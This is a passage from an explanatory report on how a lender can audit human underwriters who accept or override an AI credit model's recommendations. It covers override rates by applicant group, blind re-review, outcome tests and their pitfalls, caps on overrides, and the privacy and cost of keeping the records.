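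Designers disagree about whether to ask people for reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. *GreenZ* (2026), a software design framework, recommends not asking. In its example, intake staff override a suggestion with one click and the software logs the override silently, because having to explain would discourage them. The experiment by Beck and colleagues supports that worry, since people accepted more wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work.

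With a silent log, however, the auditor could count overrides but not check the reasons for them. A better compromise is to have underwriters click one reason for every decision, with equally short menus for agreeing and disagreeing with the AI. The lender could test this by giving half its underwriters the menus and the other half a silent log for a month, then comparing their override rates.

The record of what the reviewer saw also needs to include any confidence level or warning. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers whether warnings of uncertainty could trigger biased overrides in credit decisions. The time spent is worth recording because hurried reviewers may rely more on the software, as *Time Pressure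 Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports.

### Override rates by group and direction

The first test needs only the model's recommendation, the decision and the applicant's group. *Measure*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST that is now due for an update, suggests keeping statistics on overrides and on how staff adjudicate cases, and tracking policy exceptions and escalations. Its suggestion on overrides doesn't mention splitting them by group or direction, though that split exposes this lender's problem.

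Underwriters approved 32% of the group A applicants whom the model would have refused, but only 7% of those in group B. This 24-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Underwriters also refused 10% of the group B applicants whom the model would have approved, compared with 3% in group A, and chance could account for little more than one point of that difference. Chance therefore doesn't explain either gap, but the applicants' scores still may. To check, the auditor could divide the people the model would have refused into those just over the risk threshold and those well over it.

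| Applicants the model would refuse | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Just over the threshold | 1,400 | 700 |
| Well over the threshold | 500 | 1,400 |
| Approved, just over | 560 (40%) | |
| Approved, well over | 40 (8%) | |
| Expected approvals at group A's rates | | 280 + 112 = 392 |
| Actual approvals | 600 | 150 |

If underwriters had approved group B at group A's overall rate, they would have made 663 low-side overrides in group B. Adjusting for the scores reduces this to 392. In this example, the scores account for about half of the shortfall, leaving about 240 missing approvals for the auditor to explain.

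The auditor should repeat the comparison for characteristics other than the one that prompted the audit. According to *Man and machine* (2026), Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from algorithmic advice in criminal sentencing.

### Whether the score changed the underwriter's mind

Recording the underwriters' views before they see the model's score lets the auditor see when the difference between the groups arises. Suppose the underwriters initially wanted to approve 680 of the group A applicants whom the model would refuse (36%) and 700 of those in group B (33%). After seeing the score, they kept 600 of those approvals in group A but only 150 in group B. They treated the groups similarly at first, then deferred to the model far more often for group B. If they had initially wanted to approve 620 and 160, the model's score would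 have had little to do with the gap.

Many designers also recommend judging first to prevent over-reliance. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduces over-reliance but that people prefer designs without it. A newer experiment gives less reason for confidence. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest doctors, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, then made it worse in steps, from 90% correct on the first ten recordings to 0% on the last ten.

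Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Those who had to judge before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first, and in the last block they did worse (52% correct, compared with 65%). Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

This is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had 24 people, and few real systems fail as completely as this one did. In the last block, the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. But the first views helped explain why participants' final accuracy fell. Their unassisted accuracy held steady, so the AI was leading them to abandon correct answers. Without the first views, the researchers could not have ruled out a decline in the participants' own judgment.

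To save time, the lender could ask for a first view on only 1,000 of its 10,000 files, chosen at random. The auditor could then compare those files with the other 9,000 to check whether asking for a first view changes the decisions.

A different experiment suggests which agreements to check first. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2. The teachers had a checklist that made the right mark easy to calculate. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI.

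When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if it was labelled as a colleague's, and about 0.3 points (22%) further away if it was labelled as an AI's. For marks that were too generous, the label made no significant difference.

If underwriters behave similarly, they will tend to let an unduly harsh score stand because it came from software. The lender would never learn of the mistake from repayment records, because the applicant gets no loan. The auditor should therefore sample the refusals on which the underwriter and the model agreed, as well as the overrides. The comparison with teachers is loose, though, because the teachers marked one imaginary exercise, with nothing at stake for a student. They also corrected harsh marks more fully than generous ones whichever label they saw, so the direction of the error mattered more than the label.

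### Comparing 20 underwriters

Team averages can hide one person's decisions, as they could have at Facebook. Suppose the lender has 20 underwriters and gives each of them 500 files at random. At the average override rate of 11.5%, an underwriter should override the model about 58 times. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that number, is

√(500 × 0.115 × 0.885) ≈ 7

An underwriter with 85 overrides is almost four standard deviations above the average, which chance would rarely produce.

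An auditor who uses the common 5% level would flag any underwriter with fewer than 44 overrides or more than 71. But each underwriter then has about a one-in-20 chance of being flagged because of random variation, so the auditor should expect one false alarm among the 20 and has a 64% chance of at least one. Widening the limits to about 36 and 79 reduces that chance to about 5%, and an underwriter with 85 overrides would still be flagged.

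These calculations depend on the lender assigning files to underwriters at random. If it gives its hardest files to its most experienced underwriter, 85 overrides may be the right number for that person. A comparison by group is also much less precise. Each underwriter sees about 105 group B applicants whom the model would refuse, and on average approves seven or eight of them. An underwriter who approves only three could easily have done so by chance, as about one in 20 would.

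An unusual count tells the auditor whose files to read first. It doesn't show that the underwriter is bad at the job. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate correct overrides, which fix a model's mistake, from wrong ones, which spoil a correct recommendation. Their definitions imply that

final accuracy = model accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

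with each term a percentage of all decisions. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time. If 8 points of the 11.5% override rate are correct and 3.5 are wrong, the final decisions are right 84.5% of the time. If 3.5 are correct and 8 are wrong, the figure is 75.5%. The override rate is the same in both cases. Bail judges who did well and badly against their algorithm also overrode it about equally often.

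The lender therefore needs a separate measure of skill. People vary widely in their skill at comparing faces, a common task for those who check software's matches. The average person is wrong in 10% to 30% of judgments about unfamiliar faces, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, while some people are nearly perfect and others barely beat chance. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Roddel, 2026) describes a study of about 4,000 people in which the better face recognisers matched the algorithms' judgments at least 15% more often. David Dobolyi, the lead author, concludes in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) that organisations should measure a person's skill at the task, as they would an AI model's.

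That study compared judgments of facial similarity, so it doesn't show how reviewers behave in live checks. It also treated agreement with software as a sign of ability, which a lender shouldn't do. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, the face-matching algorithm did better than most people even when they had its help. But a lender employs underwriters partly because they have facts the credit model lacks, so the underwriter who agrees with the model most may be adding nothing.

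A better test would give every underwriter the same 100 closed files, half of them with a known mistake in the model's input, such as a salary entered without its last digit. The set needs both right and wrong recommendations. In earlier work described in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people did better when the software was right and worse when it was wrong, so a test with only correct recommendations would overstate everyone's performance. An underwriter who catches 70% of the 50 errors has a true rate of roughly 57% to 83%. That range is precise enough to decide who needs training but not to rank 20 people.

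Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests planting known errors in reviewers' samples and measuring how often the reviewers catch them. This would be more realistic than an announced test, because people probably take more care when they know someone is checking. The lender would have to use invented applicants, or correct the error before a real applicant received a decision.

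### Blind re-review

Before a second underwriter re-reviews a file blind, the auditor should remove the first underwriter's notes as well as the score and the decision, and the applicant's name where possible. The number of random files needed to estimate how often the two decisions differ is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected disagreement rate and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 385 files.

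A random sample of that size is enough to answer only the general question. It would contain about 44 overrides, about six of them low-side overrides in group B. The margin of error on the gap between the two groups' disagreement rates would also be about 6 percentage points, and reducing it to 3 would take about 770 files from each group.

The auditor can get more from the same effort by sampling where the doubt is greatest. Underwriters upheld the model's refusal of 1,300 people in group A and 1,950 in group B. Suppose the auditor takes 200 of these files from each group, and the second underwriters would approve 10% of them in group A and 25% in group B. The gap is 15 points, with a margin of about 7. At those rates, about 130 of all the people whose refusals were upheld in group A, and 490 in group B, might have got a loan from a different underwriter. To estimate the disagreement rate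 for the whole lender, the auditor would have to weight these files by their true share of all its decisions.

A disagreement doesn't show which underwriter was right. Two careful underwriters will sometimes disagree about a close case, so the auditor should have two people independently re-review the same 100 files. If they disagree with each other 9% of the time, a 10% disagreement with the original decisions is not unusual. The re-reviewers also don't see the score, which may have given the original underwriter a good reason to refuse the loan.

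Missing documents are a more serious problem. If underwriters asked people in group A for proof of income but refused people in group B without asking, a second reader would find no proof of income in group B's files and refuse those applicants too. The re-review would then appear to confirm unfair decisions. The record therefore includes document requests, so the auditor can compare how often underwriters asked each group for more evidence, among applicants with similar scores and similar gaps in their files.

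### The outcome test, and how it can mislead

Two years later, the lender can see how its low-side overrides turned out. Suppose 72 of the 600 borrowers in group A (12%) and 6 of the 150 in group B (4%) have defaulted. An underwriter who applied one standard should accept the same risk in both groups. Group B's lower rate suggests that underwriters approved only its safest applicants and turned away others who were no riskier than many they accepted in group A. The 8-point gap is about twice what chance would easily produce, but group B's rate is fragile because it is based on only six defaults.

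But the same default rates can arise when underwriters treat everyone alike. Suppose they approve anyone whose true risk is below 15%, regardless of group, and the people they approve are of two kinds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, with a 2% risk | 100 | 125 |
| Approved, with a 14% risk | 500 | 25 |
| Expected defaults | 2 + 70 = 72 | 2.5 + 3.5 = 6 |
| Default rate | 12% | 4% |

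The test compares the average risk of borrowers in each group, but the underwriters' standard sets the highest risk they will accept. Here that limit is 14% for both groups. Group A's average is higher only because more of its members are close to the limit. Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

The outcome test can also hide a real difference in standards. If half of the approved borrowers in group A have a 2% risk of default and half have a 14% risk, 8% will default. If underwriters reject everyone in group B with a risk above 10%, and everyone they approve has an 8% risk, 8% will default there too. The test would show no difference, even though underwriters refused people in group B whom they would have accepted in group A.

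The auditor can better estimate the risk of borrowers near the limit by comparing strict and lenient underwriters, as researchers did with bail judges. Suppose the stricter half of the team approved 250 of the group A applicants whom the model would refuse, and 28 defaulted. The more lenient half, with a similar set of files, approved 350, and 44 defaulted. The 100 extra approvals brought 16 extra defaults, so the risk near the limit was about 16%. In group B, the stricter half approved 50 such applicants and two defaulted, while the lenient half approved 100 and four defaulted. The 50 extra approvals brought two extra defaults, or 4%. This would be better evidence of a stricter standard for group B if files were assigned at random and the lenient underwriters would have approved everyone the strict ones did.

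The lender has too few cases to estimate the extra defaults in group A reliably. Chance alone could put the number anywhere from none to more than 30. The lender would need several years of records, and its standards might change during that time.

No outcome test can cover the 400 high-side overrides, because the lender can't observe whether applicants it refused would have repaid (the selective labels problem). Three-quarters of these refusals were in group B. Blind re-review is the best check on all 400 that doesn't require lending the applicants money.

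### What a cap on overrides would do

A lender that finds a problem like this might limit how many overrides each underwriter can make. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a caseworker should spend a fixed number of overrides over a fixed period. The best rule is to override only if the gain in the current case is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later. With V(τ, k) as the best total result the caseworker can expect with τ cases left and k overrides, the minimum gain is

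V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Suppose an underwriter has two files and one override left. An override gains nothing in half of all files, $100 in a quarter and $500 in the other quarter. Saving the override for the last file gains $150 on average, so the underwriter should pass over a $100 gain in the first file but take a $500 one.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions of gains, the override rate depends on the distribution's shape and not on the size of the gains. The caseworker should save overrides if a few cases matter far more than the rest, but it makes sense to use them early if most gains are similar. They also found that override rates in St. Louis homelessness services were highest on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. This fits the pattern of early use, but staffing and intake schedules could also explain it.

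A cap on overrides can make an applicant's result depend on the date. When someone applies on the last day of the quarter, the underwriter may have no overrides left, however strong the case for one. A lender with a cap should record how many overrides remained at each decision and check whether one group tends to apply later in the period.

A cap could also improve the lender's figures without solving the problem. If it halved every kind of override, the final impact ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, but underwriters would still approve people in group A against the model's recommendation more than four times as often as people in group B.

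### Objections to keeping these records

Some underwriters will write reasons to satisfy the auditor, and a menu makes this easy. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) argues that an explanation must record the reasoning as it occurred, not summarize it later. Contestability's comment on Colorado's rules, *Making review rights usable*, likewise asks for records made at the time that show what the human decision-maker considered. Locking each entry when the underwriter makes it prevents later editing but doesn't ensure that the entry is true.

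The auditor can check reasons against the documents. If 100 files cite a signed job offer and only 70 contain one, the other 30 need an explanation. Second underwriters can choose a reason in the blind re-review. If they rarely choose the same one as the first underwriter for the same decision, the reason codes are too vague or people are picking them carelessly.

Staff may reasonably see this as surveillance. The lender could easily use a log of every decision and the minutes spent on it to make people work faster, which would leave them less time to question the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says overriding should not hurt anyone's career under a system that rewards speed. The lender could promise not to use override counts or times in pay and promotion decisions, and let underwriters see their own records and respond to any finding. Testing 20 underwriters at the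 5% level would also probably flag at least one by chance, so the lender should read the files behind an unusual count before discussing anyone's job.

The records also create privacy risks for applicants because they combine financial documents with race, sex or age. Underwriters should not see group data they don't need for the decision, so the lender can store it separately and give the auditor a code that links it to the rest of the record. NIST recommends access controls for sensitive data and monitoring of internal queries for patterns that single out individuals. Where the law doesn't let a lender ask about race, the auditor may have to estimate it from names and addresses, which adds errors and can make a real gap between groups harder to detect. The lender has to keep the decision records until it knows how the loans turned out, but it can usually delete copies of bank statements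 sooner, once it has recorded what they showed.

The cost is moderate for a lender of this size. If choosing a reason and sometimes entering a first view adds an average of 20 seconds to each file, 10,000 files take about 56 extra hours. Re-reviewing 385 files at half an hour each takes about 193 hours. At $60 an hour, the total is about $15,000, or $1.50 per application, plus the cost of changing the software. A lender could spend less by re-reviewing fewer files, but it would be hard to do without the basic record because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

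A small lender may have too few overrides to compare default rates. With 500 applications instead of 10,000, the same pattern would produce 30 low-side overrides in group A and seven or eight in group B. Default rates of 12% and 4% would then mean three or four defaults in group A and probably none in group B, too few to compare the groups reliably. The lender could combine several years of records if its rules and model stayed much the same. It could also compare individual files, as the OCC's examiners do.
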